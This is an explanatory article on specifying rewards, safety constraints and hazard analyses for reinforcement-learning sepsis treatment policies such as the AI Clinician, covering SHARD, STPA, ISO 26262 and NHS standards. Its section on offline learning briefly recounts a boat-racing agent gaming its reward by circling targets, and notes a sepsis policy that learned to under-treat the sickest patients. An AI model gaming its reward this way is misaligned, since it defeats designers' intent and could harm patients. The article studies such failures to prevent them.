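# Specifying reward functions and safety constraints for learned treatment policies in medicine

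## How a treatment policy is learned from patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make a sequence of decisions by maximising a numerical reward. In medicine, the result is a treatment policy, a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a recommended treatment or dose. Researchers have built such policies for insulin, anaesthesia, mechanical ventilation and many other treatments. The designer must choose the reward, and anything it omits affects the recommendations only if the designer adds a separate rule for it.

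Sepsis is the field's recurring test case. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) gives three reasons: treatment is a sequence of decisions, the consequences are serious, and large collections of intensive-care records exist.

### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Blood pressure often falls, so the organs receive too little blood. Doctors raise the pressure mainly with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, which constrict the blood vessels. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe septic shock as the stage at which fluids alone no longer maintain the pressure and the patient needs vasopressors. More than 40% of patients in septic shock die in hospital.

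The usual target is mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) recommends an initial MAP target of 65 mm Hg for adults in septic shock and suggests a range of 60 to 65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 or older. It also suggests giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient) and recommends norepinephrine as the first vasopressor.

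Too much or too little of either treatment can harm a patient, and the guidelines leave much undecided. If organs still lack blood after the first 30 mL/kg of fluid, the Campaign accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to giving more, and it rates the evidence as low certainty. A learned policy is appealing largely because it might help fill this gap. Hospital databases hold records of thousands of patients whose doctors balanced the two treatments differently, and the outcomes might show which choices worked for which patients.

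Doctors use the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) to measure how ill a patient is. It assigns 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting. Higher scores are worse, and the maximum is 24. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, published by Ranzani, Singer and colleagues in October 2025, is the first revision in 30 years and introduces new variables and thresholds. Sepsis policies from before that date use the original score, usually to describe the patient and sometimes as part of the reward.

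### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical form is a Markov decision process, in which treatment proceeds in steps that all have the same parts. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) sets out this form for medical use.

The *state*, s, describes the patient at that moment by age, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action*, a, is what the clinician gives, here a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. The *transition* probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that a patient in state s who receives action a will be in state s′ at the next step. The "Markov" in the name refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on the patient's earlier states or treatments. A designer can make this assumption less restrictive by including some of the patient's history in the state.

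The *reward*, r, is the number attached to each step. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, note that medical designs usually combine short-term rewards, based for example on severity scores, with a long-term one for an outcome such as survival. The *discount*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy*, π, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards:

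J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E stands for the average over all the courses that treatment might take under that policy.

The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward to expect if the patient is in state s, the clinician gives a now, and the policy chooses every later dose. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the states that may come next. Once the algorithm has good estimates of Q, the best policy is to choose the action with the highest value in each state.

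### One patient over twelve hours

An imaginary 58-year-old woman weighing 70 kg is in septic shock and needs a new treatment decision every four hours. The designer sets the reward at +100 if she is alive after 90 days, −100 if she is not, and 0 at intermediate steps. The discount factor is 0.99. To keep the calculation short, her record ends after three steps.

| Hours | MAP at start (mm Hg) | SOFA | Fluid (mL) | Norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) | Reward |
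|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 54 | 9 | 2,100 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4–8 | 61 | 9 | 250 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8–12 | 67 | 7 | 100 | 0.20 | +100 |

She survives, so the sum from the first step is 0 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 100 = 98.01. If she had died, it would have been −98.01.

Now go back to hour 4 and compare two options. Option A is the one in the table: raise norepinephrine to 0.25 and give a little fluid. Option B keeps norepinephrine at 0.10 and gives another litre of fluid. Suppose that among similar patients in the records, 70% of those who received A were improving four hours later and 30% were deteriorating. For B the split was 55% and 45%. Suppose also that 90% of improving patients survive, which makes that state worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, and that 45% of deteriorating patients survive, which makes theirs worth −10. Then:

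Q(A) = 0.99 × (0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × −10) = 52.5

Q(B) = 0.99 × (0.55 × 80 + 0.45 × −10) = 39.1

The policy recommends A. Her MAP spent eight hours below target, and option A multiplies the vasopressor dose by 2.5 in a single step, but these facts affect the recommendation only to the extent that they change her probability of survival, as estimated from other patients.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, the best-known system of this kind, has almost exactly that reward. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and described each step by 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750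 groups by similarity, and each group became one state. Two more states represented death and discharge.

The team divided fluid doses and vasopressor doses into five bands each, with "none" as the lowest, which gave 25 possible actions. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each action had led from one state to another, and dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times. The reward was +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death. With a discount factor of 0.99 and at most 18 steps, a death at the end of the record counted nearly as much as an early one.

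Komorowski and colleagues trained 500 versions of the policy, each on a different clustering, and kept the one with the highest worst-case estimate of its value on held-out patients. They then compared it with doctors' actual decisions in 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors. The policy tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It would have had these patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the actual 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the recommendations.

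No patient had received a dose on the system's advice, so the team estimated these values from clinicians' past decisions (off-policy evaluation), and any flaws in the records affect the estimates. The second database had no 90-day follow-up, so the team used death in hospital as the outcome there instead.

Such systems are still research tools. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (SEP-1 is an American quality measure for sepsis care) identifies the lack of prospective randomised trials as a major barrier to adoption, and concludes that doctors should treat most outputs as hypotheses rather than prescriptions. Zhao reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning across healthcare. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning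 to the narrower question of when to add a second vasopressor to norepinephrine, using records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals.

Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) describes a study in which investigators ran the AI Clinician in "shadow mode", showing off-duty clinicians its output on batches of patient data. Veeva's trial listing for the next stage, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes real-time use on dedicated bedside computers in four British intensive-care units.

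The system only advises and a doctor decides, but a badly specified reward can still harm patients because the advice influences what doctors prescribe. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed 86 intensive-care doctors patient cases on a screen, sometimes with the AI Clinician's suggested doses. Seeing the suggestion shifted prescriptions by an average of 90 mL of fluid per hour and 0.05 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. The doctors were volunteers and were not treating real patients, but the shift is large enough to matter clinically. Adding a short explanation of the advice made no appreciable difference to the shift.

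### Learning without trying treatments

In a computer game or a robot simulator, a learning algorithm tries actions at random and observes the results. Doing this with vasopressors would mean giving patients doses that nobody thinks are right for them. Researchers therefore mostly use offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of past records and never tries a treatment itself.

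The first difficulty in specifying a reward for a policy learned from patient records is that the designer cannot watch the policy act. Riachi and colleagues recall a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded points collected along the course. The trained agent circled, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race. A designer who sees this can quickly change the reward and try again. The designer of a sepsis policy can see only the doses it recommends for patients who in fact received different treatment.

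The records also contain little or no data on some combinations of patient state and dose. The learned values for these combinations are extrapolations, and Riachi and colleagues report that standard methods tend to overestimate them. They discuss one sepsis policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill patients. Its reward penalised high SOFA scores, so aggressive treatment of very sick patients was associated with low total rewards. The records contained no comparable patients whom doctors had left untreated, so the data could not correct the impression that aggressive treatment caused the low totals.

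The records also omit some of the reasons for doctors' choices. Suppose doctors mostly chose option B, the extra litre, for patients with cold, mottled skin, a sign they saw at the bedside but did not enter in the database. The 45% deterioration rate would then reflect those patients' condition much more than the effect of the fluid. Accounting for the sign could eliminate or reverse the 13-point gap between the options, but no amount of further training on the same records would reveal this. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Zhao says plainly that cautious offline algorithms, which keep the policy close to what doctors did, reduce extrapolation but do not correct confounding.

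Habli and colleagues give examples of clinical information that patient records miss. Electronic records cannot capture the fluid that a patient loses through skin and breath, so the recorded fluid balance may be wrong, and the system could recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly waterlogged. A doctor may also disregard a very abnormal blood test because the sample was probably faulty, but the database keeps the result without recording the doctor's doubt.

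Sometimes the record doesn't show that the doctors' goal has changed. When doctors judge further treatment futile, they are no longer trying to maximise survival, so they stop vasopressors and the patient dies. Komorowski and colleagues saw that such cases would distort the policy, so they excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the data, and died within 24 hours of that point. The exclusion was sensible, but it depended on clinicians knowing that the problem existed.

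### What the designer can specify

The designer cannot watch the policy in use or recover every reason behind the data, so much depends on what the specification states explicitly. It can contain three kinds of statement.

The reward defines what the policy should pursue. It includes any penalties, which are negative terms in the same sum, so enough reward elsewhere can outweigh them. In the example, a penalty of 5 for raising norepinephrine sharply would lower option A from 52.5 to 47.5, which is above B's 39.1, so the policy would still recommend the sharp rise. A penalty of 20 would reverse the choice for this patient, but not for one whose estimated benefit was large enough to outweigh it.

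An expected-cost limit states how much of something undesirable the policy may cause on average. The designer defines a cost c for each step, separate from the reward, and sets a ceiling d:

E[c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …] ≤ d

Suppose a policy may average at most 0.5 four-hour steps per patient with norepinephrine above 0.45 µg/kg/min. It may not exceed that average, however much doing so would improve expected survival. But the limit doesn't restrict how those steps are distributed among patients. If 90 patients in 100 never exceed the dose and the other ten exceed it for five steps each, the average is exactly 0.5, so the policy meets the limit even though ten patients each spend 20 hours at a very high dose.

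A per-decision limit is a rule about what the policy must never recommend. It applies to each dose separately, regardless of the expected reward. In the example, the policy raises norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.25 µg/kg/min. A rule that the dose may rise by no more than 0.10 µg/kg/min in one step would limit the new dose to 0.20, and the same rule would apply to every patient.

Zhao argues that designers should not express firm clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, since optimisation can accept the penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere, and that limits on averages may be inadequate where a rare violation is severe. Both points follow from the arithmetic above. However, not every important concern should become a per-decision limit, because someone must know in advance which doses are wrong in which states. This is rarely certain in sepsis. For example, the Surviving Sepsis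 Campaign allows immediate vasopressors alongside fluid in unstable shock "on a case-by-case basis". A cap that protects most patients may deny a necessary dose to a few. A per-decision limit also can't account for facts missing from the patient's record.

The original AI Clinician was rewarded only for patient survival and had no expected-cost limit. Its one restriction on individual doses confined the policy to options that doctors had chosen reasonably often in similar patients. This rule excludes doses with little data behind them, but it can still allow a common dose that is dangerous for a particular patient.

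## Finding the ways a dosing recommendation can harm

A designer can write a penalty or a limit only for a danger that someone has already identified. Safety engineers look for dangers through hazard analysis, a structured search for hazards (situations that could lead to harm if nobody controls them). For a learned dosing policy, the search has to cover every step from the patient's record to the drug entering the vein, because a bad recommendation causes harm only if someone acts on it, and an error at the pump can cause harm even when the recommendation is good.

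### Mapping the workflow

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, carried out such an analysis for vasopressor dosing. They adapted a published sepsis policy that uses a neural network to estimate action values and, like the AI Clinician, chooses among five bands of fluid and five of vasopressor. They began by drawing the clinical workflow that the policy would join. After staff have screened the patient for sepsis, it has four main steps:

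1. A doctor chooses initial doses of fluid and vasopressor.
2. The doctor sees the policy's recommendation for the same patient.
3. The doctor makes the final decision.
4. A nurse gives the drugs.

Most advisory systems in healthcare skip step 1 and start by showing their advice, which the doctor accepts or changes. Jia and colleagues had the doctor record an initial dose so that a later trial could measure how much the advice changes it. They were concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. If the trial went well, they would consider removing the step. But the step may also protect patients, since a doctor who has just written down 0.10 µg/kg/min is more likely to question advice to give 0.80. Removing it would therefore require a new hazard analysis, even if the policy stayed the same.

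In step 4, nurses usually adjust the dose at the bedside, within the doctor's general guidance, so the dose the patient gets can differ from both the recommendation and the doctor's decision.

### Guidewords and six vasopressor hazards

In the 1960s, engineers developed the Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP) to find dangers in industrial plants. A team goes through the design one flow at a time and applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, the team asks what would happen if more liquid than intended passed through a pipe, or if it ran backwards. Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) applies the same method to flows of information. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARD as a tool for the design team to use while the design can still change. For each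 plausible deviation, the team records possible causes, effects and existing protection, and then either justifies the design or recommends a change.

Jia and colleagues' team consisted of two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers. They applied the SHARD guidewords to vasopressor delivery and identified six hazards.

| Guideword | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
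| Omission | The action never happens | The patient receives no vasopressor |
| Commission | The action happens although nobody intended it | The patient receives an unnecessary vasopressor |
| Late | The action happens later than intended | The patient receives the vasopressor after a delay |
| Incorrect | The action has the wrong content | The patient receives the wrong vasopressor |
| Incorrect | | The patient receives a wrong single dose |
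| Incorrect | | The dose changes suddenly between one step and the next |
| Early | The action happens sooner than intended | None listed |

A sudden change in dose differs from a single wrong dose because both doses may be reasonable by themselves. A patient in deep shock may need 0.80 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and a recovering patient may need none, but switching from one to the other in a single step is dangerous. The body clears half of a norepinephrine dose within seconds or minutes, so blood pressure responds quickly. Jia and colleagues list acute low blood pressure, stroke, kidney failure and heart attack as possible effects of a sharp drop in dose. A sharp rise could cause high blood pressure, abnormal heart rhythms, stroke, raised pressure in the skull or fluid in the lungs.

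They left out "early" because researchers were still studying whether patients with sepsis benefit from starting vasopressors sooner. That is a fair reason not to call an early start a hazard, since SHARD looks for departures from what the designers intend and clinicians had not agreed on when treatment should start. However, "early" in SHARD can also mean before some other event that should come first. A recommendation that reached the doctor before the laboratory result it depends on would be hazardous whatever the trials find. Stefanakos and colleagues analysed a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays and found that premature actions were a common source of hazards.

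"Wrong single dose" is also difficult to use in sepsis, because there is often no agreed right dose to compare with. A sudden change is easier to recognise, because doctors normally change vasopressor doses gradually and anyone with the record can subtract one dose from the next.

### Nineteen causes of a sudden change

Jia and colleagues worked backwards through the workflow to find the causes of each hazard. They started with the nurse giving the drug and asked what could go wrong within that step, then what could be wrong with the information or instructions reaching it. A faulty input to one step is a faulty output of the step before, so they could repeat the procedure until they reached the patient's data. For the sudden change of dose, this produced 19 causes, which fall into four groups.

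| Where the cause arises | Causes, with Jia and colleagues' numbering |
|---|---|
| Equipment | (1) The line kinks. (2) The pump fails, for example because of an electrical fault or a badly fitted syringe. (3) The line is not connected to the patient, who may have pulled it out. |
| Staff | (4) Nobody adds the drug to the syringe, which contains only saline. (5) The nurse prepares the wrong dose. (6) The nurse adjusts the dose inappropriately. (7) The doctor does not check the current dose. (8) The doctor's own initial choice is a sharp change. (9) The policy recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it. |
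| Model design | (10) The state describes the patient inadequately. (11) The reward is too coarse. (12) The training cost function is unsuitable. (13) The training settings are poorly tuned. (14) The training data are unsuitable. |
| Input data | (15) The data are corrupted. (16) Someone enters another patient's data. (17) Someone enters wrong values, for example in the wrong units. (18) The test results belong to another patient. (19) The test results are incorrect. |

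The cost function in cause 12 measures the error that training minimises. It is separate from the safety cost that an expected-cost limit restricts.

The boundaries between the groups are approximate. Jia and colleagues point out that a pump may stop because of a technical fault or because someone fitted the syringe badly. Still, only five of the 19 causes lie in the design of the model, so a perfect reward function would leave the other 14 in place, and a kinked line, for example, could still cut off the drug as abruptly as a bad recommendation to stop it.

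The causes also depend on one another. In this workflow, a design fault in causes 10 to 14 reaches the patient only through cause 9, when the doctor accepts the bad advice, so the doctor's review protects against those five. It offers less protection against an incorrect test result, because the doctor and the policy may both rely on that result. If the laboratory mistakenly reports a dangerously high lactate, the doctor may choose a large dose increase in step 1 and then see the policy recommend one too.

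The five model causes are much less specific than the rest. "Kink of line" describes a physical event that a pump alarm can detect, whereas "Reward function used for RL model is coarse" identifies what the designer should examine but not how coarseness would produce a jump in dose or how coarse is too coarse. SHARD can't supply that detail because nobody wrote the policy's rules and there is no line of reasoning to inspect. Jia and colleagues had to train the policy and count its jumps to learn how serious the problem was. They then retrained it to reduce the jumps.

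### Harm when every part works

Analysts use SHARD to examine how each step might deviate from its purpose. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem. An accident may happen because a component fails or because working components interact badly.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out four stages. Analysts first list the losses to prevent, such as death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop a controller, which may be a person, an organisation or an algorithm, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a "process model", a picture of the current state of the process, which can be wrong or out of date.

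In the third stage, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. They consider four ways in which any action might be unsafe:

- the controller does not take it when it is needed;
- the controller takes it when it is harmful, or takes it incorrectly;
- the controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Each entry must state the context that makes the action unsafe. For example, "the policy recommends stopping norepinephrine" becomes an unsafe control action only with the context "while the patient's blood pressure still depends on it." The fourth stage is to identify what could make the controller act this way. These causes are called loss scenarios.

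An imaginary case shows what this adds. At 14:10 a patient's blood pressure falls and the nurse raises the norepinephrine, as the doctor's instructions allow. The policy uses averages over four-hour steps. At 14:15 its data still include the low pressure but not the nurse's adjustment, so it recommends an increase. The doctor opens the summary, sees the same low pressure and agrees. The patient receives two increases for one fall in pressure. The nurse, the policy and the doctor each acted as the workflow specified, but the policy gets no feedback from the pump. Drawing the control loops should reveal this gap.

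Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a reinforcement-learning algorithm that would set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas, a device that measures glucose and delivers insulin automatically. The lead author worked with two reinforcement-learning researchers, one of whom developed such algorithms. The two hazards were giving more insulin than the patient needs at that time and giving less. The team derived 17 unsafe control actions from four control actions, then found seven loss scenarios. These included a faulty glucose sensor, damaged tubing, a controller that samples glucose too often or too rarely, and a poorly designed reward function.

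They repeated the analysis with wider boundaries. When they treated the developer as the controller, writing the reward became a control action that could be unsafe. For example, the developer might write a reward that favours quick falls in glucose over the patient's long-term health. A third analysis covered patient care, where a physician might prescribe the device to someone it does not suit, or a caregiver might misread an alert. The technology was still at the research stage, so no one could check the list against accidents in use.

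The boundaries also affect how an advisory system appears in the analysis. In another case, Rismani and colleagues studied an algorithm that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. They drew one control structure in which the alarm is feedback that doctors may ignore, and another in which the algorithm controls the doctors because the hospital requires them to respond. A sepsis dosing policy could change in the same way, with its code unaltered, if a hospital began asking doctors to justify every departure from the policy's advice.

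Other analysts have used STPA on the equipment and records around such a policy. Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues extended it to electromagnetic interference, using an insulin infusion pump as their case, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis Approach to Analyse EMI-related Hazards and Prioritise Loss Scenarios* (2024). Masci, Zhang and colleagues added categories to STPA for the causes of faults in medical device user-interface software. Kim applied the method to electronic health records, where several of the input-data causes in the sepsis list would arise, in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2025).

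### Testing a trained policy by phase

STPA expects the analyst to know how each controller decides, which is mostly impossible with a neural network. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced part of the analysis with experiments. They train the policy on the whole task but test it separately on each phase. They look for the four types of unsafe control action, then disturb the conditions, for example by adding noise to the sensors or delaying the response to a command. They respond to failures by restricting where the policy may operate or by changing its reward and training, and then test it again.

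They demonstrated the method on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package in a forest. The task had three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing), and the published results cover obstacle avoidance. The drone got past a single tree in all 20 flights with no wind, and in 11 of 20 with a wind of 9 metres per second. Although every windless flight counted as a success, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which a test that recorded only completed flights would have missed.

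There is little evidence that revising the training to address the hazards helps. Senczyszyn and colleagues changed the training by adding wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but their paper omits the results. Slides from the previous year, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), report that training with wind raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. The slides give no details of the test, and they report that the baseline flights kept the required distance, which contradicts the later paper.

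Sepsis treatment also has phases. Jia and colleagues note that it often begins with resuscitation and continues into a more stable period, but they chose to cover both in one workflow. The three-phase division below only illustrates what phase-by-phase testing might look for.

| Phase | An unsafe recommendation | When similar advice could be right |
|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation | Give no vasopressor although MAP is still 54 mm Hg after the first fluid | The patient has recovered and holds a normal pressure without the drug |
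| Stabilisation | Raise norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.80 µg/kg/min after one low reading | The patient is collapsing and the doctor has confirmed the reading |
| Weaning | Cut norepinephrine from 0.20 to 0 in one step because MAP has reached 68 mm Hg | The patient has already kept her pressure through several smaller reductions |

An average over all patients and phases could hide each of these. If weaning steps are a small part of the records, a policy may handle them badly and still have a high estimated value.

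The disturbances would need adapting as well. A tester could add error to the blood-pressure readings, withhold the latest lactate result or convert a value into the wrong units, and see whether the recommended dose jumps. This would test directly for several of the input-data causes that Jia and colleagues list. The drone's testers could see whether it crashed, but past records don't show what would have happened to a patient if the recommendation had changed. A patient simulator could estimate that outcome, but the strength of this evidence would depend on how well it reproduced responses to doses that are rare in the records.

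### What each method misses

SHARD and STPA need no trained policy, so a team can use them before choosing a reward and find a missing alarm or a badly placed approval step with little effort. The two methods overlap in practice. SHARD is meant to focus on deviations within a flow of information, yet Jia and colleagues' cause 9 is an interaction between a policy and a doctor. Stefanakos and colleagues used both methods on the same workflow, SHARD for technical and procedural deviations and STPA for unsafe actions arising from people's interaction with the robot. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing or from someone misreading the state of the system, even though no component was at fault.

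Both methods depend on the analysts who use them. SHARD requires analysts to apply the guidewords with imagination, and its results lose value if the finished system differs from the design they analysed. STPA describes relationships as control and feedback, which Rismani and colleagues acknowledge is a poor fit for shared decisions and social influence. This limitation matters in intensive care, where a nurse may talk a junior doctor out of a dose without any formal power to refuse it. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds analyse the same system and compare their lists.

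Of the three methods, only RL-STPA can show how often a policy behaves dangerously. But it covers only the phases and disturbances that the testers choose, and Senczyszyn and colleagues accept that it may miss rare cases.

Confounding could escape all three. A policy misled by an unrecorded sign, such as the mottled skin in the earlier example, could still give recommendations that are steady from step to step, arrive on time and barely change when a tester adds noise. Cause 14, unsuitable training data, includes this fault in principle, but the team could recognise the fault only if they knew the sign was missing.

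### Rating severity and likelihood

An analysis can reveal more hazards than a team can address at once, so the team ranks them by risk. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The manufacturer sets the scales for both and decides what risk is acceptable. In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 covers organisations that put health software into use, and Jia and colleagues based their severity ratings on it.

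The NHS defines severity by the injury and the number of patients affected. A death or permanently life-changing injury is "major" if it affects one patient and "catastrophic" if it affects several. A severe injury to one patient who should recover in the short term is "considerable". Jia and colleagues rated the sudden change of vasopressor dose "major/considerable", which fits a hazard that might kill a patient or cause a serious but temporary injury.

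The NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, a clinical safety report, uses five categories of likelihood, from "very high", meaning certain or almost certain, to "very low", meaning a negligible or nearly negligible possibility. "Medium" means "possible". A matrix then combines the two ratings into a level of risk. The team introduces controls for the worst hazards, then rates those hazards again. According to the British defence ministry's guidance, *Safety Risk Matrices*, the bands on either scale may be verbal or numerical.

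Verbal bands such as "low" and "very low" are quick to use but leave a lot to judgement. Suppose a policy recommends a sudden dose change for 10% of patients, doctors accept the advice in one case out of five, and one patient in 20 who receives such a change suffers serious injury. The probability of serious injury is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one patient in 1,000. One team might call this "low" and another "very low". The calculation still separates what the team can measure from what it must assume. The team can get the first number by running the policy on past records. The second depends on how doctors behave with real patients, which a hospital cannot observe until it uses the system. If doctors reject more of these recommendations, harm becomes less likely but no less severe.

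A hazard can affect many patients when its cause lies in the model. Jia and colleagues give the sudden change one severity rating, whichever of the 19 causes produces it. But a kinked line endangers one patient, while a coarse reward affects every copy of the policy, so the same dangerous advice could reach patients in several hospitals before anyone notices a pattern. This could raise the hazard from major to catastrophic on the NHS scale, so a team that considers only one patient at a time may rate the model's faults too low.

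## Assigning safety requirements to the model, the device and the clinician

Once a team knows how a dosing recommendation could harm a patient, it must state what has to happen instead and decide who or what will ensure it. To guard against a sudden change in vasopressor dose, the team could assign the requirement to the policy, the screen that shows its advice, the doctor, the nurse, the pump or the hospital's procedures. If the team doesn't assign it explicitly, the developers may rely on the doctor to catch a bad dose while the doctor assumes that the developers have ruled it out.

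Other industries have detailed rules for assigning safety requirements to the parts of a system. These rules belong to functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The general standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Medical software has its own standards, but ISO 26262 is more explicit about when one part of a system may make up for weakness in another.

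### From a hazard to a requirement

Under ISO 26262, engineers write a safety goal for each hazard. From the goal they derive functional safety requirements, which state what must happen without choosing the technology, and then technical safety requirements for particular hardware and software. *AD-EYE* (2019), which describes a simulation platform for checking such designs early, explains that engineers allocate the requirements at every stage to the parts they have defined by then. Applied to vasopressors, the chain might look like this:

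| Stage | Vasopressor example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The dose changes suddenly between one step and the next |
| Safety goal | The dose shall not change suddenly unless a doctor has judged the change necessary |
| Functional safety requirement | The system shall warn the doctor before they accept a large change |
| Technical safety requirement | The screen shall show the dose now running beside the recommended dose and highlight any difference above a set limit |

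Engineers also give each safety goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The level determines how rigorous the design, testing and documentation must be. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the requirements derived from a goal inherit its level. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest of their levels.

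Three ratings determine the level: the severity of the injury, how often people are in a situation where the fault could hurt them (exposure), and how easily someone could still prevent the harm (controllability). *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the full table. For the most severe injuries, the levels are:

| Exposure | Easy to control | Moderately hard to control | Very hard to control |
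|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | None | None | A |
| Low | None | A | B |
| Medium | A | B | C |
| High | B | C | D |

A patient on norepinephrine is exposed to a sudden dose change at every step, so a team using this table would start in the bottom row. For the same patient, drug and policy, the goal gets level B if the team assumes that bedside staff will nearly always correct a bad dose in time, and level D if it assumes that they usually can't.

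ISO 26262 also builds a level of acceptable risk into the table. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that a team therefore can't set a different level, whereas IEC 61508 allows this.

According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the ISO 26262 car safety standard tacitly assumes that a vehicle is safe once a faulty function switches off. This assumption fails for a self-driving car at speed. It also fails for a vasopressor pump, because stopping the drug is itself a hazard. An advisory policy can stop making recommendations more safely, provided that a doctor is still choosing the doses.

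### Splitting a requirement between two parts

A complex component such as a neural network may be unable to meet a high integrity level. ISO 26262 then lets engineers assign the same requirement to two parts, each at a lower level. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits: D becomes C and A, or B and B; C becomes B and A; B becomes A and A.

The standard's name for this is ASIL decomposition, which is misleading because each of the two parts must be able to satisfy the whole original requirement alone. The parts must also be "sufficiently independent", so that no single fault makes both fail and a failure of one does not cause the other to fail.

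A separate check gives much less protection if the errors that cause a policy's dangerous recommendations also cause the check to miss them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy recommends a dangerous jump in one decision out of 100, and the check misses one dangerous jump out of 100. If the misses are unrelated to the causes of the jumps, a dangerous jump goes undetected in one decision out of 10,000. If half the jumps instead come from incorrect laboratory results that also make the check miss them, the rate rises to about one in 200, or 50 times as high.

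This scheme can credit a person's involvement in two places, which makes it easy to count the same protection twice. Suppose a team rates the sudden change as easy to control because a doctor reviews every dose, which lowers the goal from D to B. If the team then splits the B requirement into two A requirements, one for the policy and one for the doctor, it has used the doctor's review to justify both reductions.

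### What the medical standards require

Medical standards have no equivalent table of levels and permitted splits. ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to set its own scales and decide what risk is acceptable. IEC 62304 covers how the manufacturer develops and maintains the software. Its current edition has three safety classes, A to C, based on how serious an injury the software could contribute to. Higher classes require more development activities and records.

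NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft second edition replaces the three classes with two levels, level I for class A and level II for classes B and C. A sepsis policy whose advice could contribute to a death would move from class C to level II, alongside software that could cause only minor injuries. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, says a national committee has discussed letting manufacturers restore some of the old distinction between B and C in their development plans.

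England adds two standards of its own, DCB0129 for developers and DCB0160 for the organisations that adopt their products. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes this guidance as legally required. Developers must run a clinical risk management process, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. The NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service says completing ISO 14971 does not exempt developers from DCB0129.

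This pair of standards roughly allocates safety requirements between the developer and the hospital. The developer can change the reward and the hospital can ensure that a senior doctor is available at night, but neither can do the other's part, so a hazard that depends on both has to appear in both sets of documents. NHS England began reviewing the two standards in December 2024, and Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) lists the risks of AI among the reasons. The consultation's closing date was 11 September 2026.

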